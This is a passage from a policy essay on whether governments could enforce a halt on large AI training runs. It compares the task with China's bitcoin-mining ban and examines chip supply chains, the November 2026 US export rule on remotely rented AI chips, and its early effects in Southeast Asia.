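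Barnett's suggestion of capping the memory of unmonitored clusters makes sense because the simplest version of the method requires every site to hold the whole model. A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 terabytes, so a cap well below that would block this version for a model of that size. It would do less against smaller models, or against methods that split a model between sites. Barnett also suggests that intelligence agencies could search for such operations directly, and that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though he thinks competent adversaries might disguise them.

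Distributed training makes AI sites more interchangeable, and so more like cryptocurrency mines. But it doesn't reduce the total number of chips that a run needs, and may increase it. Somebody still has to obtain them all, and a government that can trace chip sales may notice many small purchases that lead back to the same buyer.

### Few chipmakers, and few makers of mining machines

The few factories that make advanced AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Barnett thinks a way to make such chips without huge factories is unlikely to emerge in the near term, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Al Ramiah and colleagues identify three points at which governments can intervene before a training run starts: when factories make the chips, when sellers distribute them,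 and when customers get access to them.

In 2018, the Chinese company Bitmain produced 70% of the world's Bitcoin mining machines, according to George and colleagues. China could have tried to stop miners and manufacturers from sending machines abroad, which might have slowed the network's recovery considerably.

China doesn't seem to have tried to stop mining hardware from moving abroad. The orders that George and colleagues describe closed mines and cut off their power, but did not cover making or exporting machines. Chinese exports of mining equipment rose after the ban, and Canaan has said that making and selling the machines remains legal. China had little reason to object, since a machine in Texas uses no Chinese electricity and its sale brings in money. Mining recovered quickly abroad while China left exports alone, so the recovery is poor evidence of what would happen if the country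 that controls the supply tried to stop relocation.

The United States restricts exports of AI chips, but not consistently. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set terms for selling China Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100, and equivalent chips. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply and that the buyer has adequate security procedures. Ten months later, the government tightened the rules on chips that Chinese companies use but do not buy.

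### The American rule on rented chips

In October 2023, American rules began barring exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for" companies headquartered in China, but the rules didn't expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Demand then shifted to Southeast Asia, where data centres bought the chips and Chinese companies rented time on them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that earlier official guidance had put rented computing outside export law.

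The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the site will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or certain other countries. This measure accounts for both a chip's peak speed and the precision of its arithmetic. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

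Enforcing a halt at 10²⁵ FLOP would require supervising every cluster above about 800 H100s, which is a very low limit. An American rule already applies nearly the same limit to one group of customers.

The rule also addresses several ways of evading it. Linked data centres that share work count as one, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a Chinese company couldn't avoid the rule by renting and linking 105 sites with 750 chips each. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts using them for a restricted customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company. If a data centre's operator won't disclose its customers, the government presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden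 use.

Exporters now also need a licence to ship these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, in The Straits Times, reports that Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, defended the new approach at a briefing on 1 December. He said that a chip's location "answers only half the question", the other half being who can use it from abroad.

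The rule depends on who owns the customer, so an American developer can still train in Malaysia, however dangerous its model. A government planning a halt could use the same licences and customer checks, but would have to base them on the size of the training run. It would then have to distinguish training from other work. The present rule mostly does not require this, except to apply an exemption for the recommendation systems of shops and social media.

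Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule also deleted a control on exporting model weights. The Biden administration had introduced this control in January 2025 for the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained on 10²⁶ operations or more, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The example run would have passed that threshold before the end of its second month, so sending a later checkpoint abroad could have required a licence. The government never enforced the regulations containing this control. The Commerce Department might still restrict a particular company's weights by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June, but its standing rules now control chips more closely than weights, which are far easier to move.

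### Early effects in Southeast Asia

The first effects came within days. According to CNA, Nvidia told the companies that build servers with its chips to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, though it was unclear whether the stop was temporary. Aolani, a Singapore company, had planned to provide computing to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance might withdraw.

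The Business Times reported that banks also began asking Zankore whether the chips could legally go to Indonesia, and that the effort to bring more lenders into its $3.1 billion loan stalled. South Korea is not one of the five listed countries, but lenders had similar questions about a planned site there because it was meant to serve a Chinese social media company. Miners had no comparable weak point, since they could move second-hand machines to Texas without a syndicate of international banks.

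Host governments have so far cooperated. Malaysia told its data centres to follow the American rule (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), and Singapore's prime minister offered to help American officials check companies there. They have reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

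These effects fall mostly on projects still waiting for their chips. Operators already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so by early December nobody could know whether they would comply. Those who don't mainly risk losing access to future chips, which may not deter an operator that needs its current cluster for only a few more months to finish a training run.

Smuggling is another risk. The Straits Times reports that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. If the allegation is true, even expensive and closely watched hardware can be smuggled in large quantities.

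The rule also may not survive in its present form, because a court might conclude that the department needed new legislation to issue it. WilmerHale reads the rule as claiming authority over a service that foreign companies provide, and notes that the department had supported a bill to give it such authority.

American controls are weakest against a host country that doesn't need American chips. Huawei has already filled a data centre at Horinger large enough for the example run, and US export licences don't govern China's use of chips it makes itself. According to CNA, China's leading developers still depend heavily on Nvidia for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training. While that dependence lasts, the United States can slow training in China, but it can't count on stopping a run there without China's agreement.
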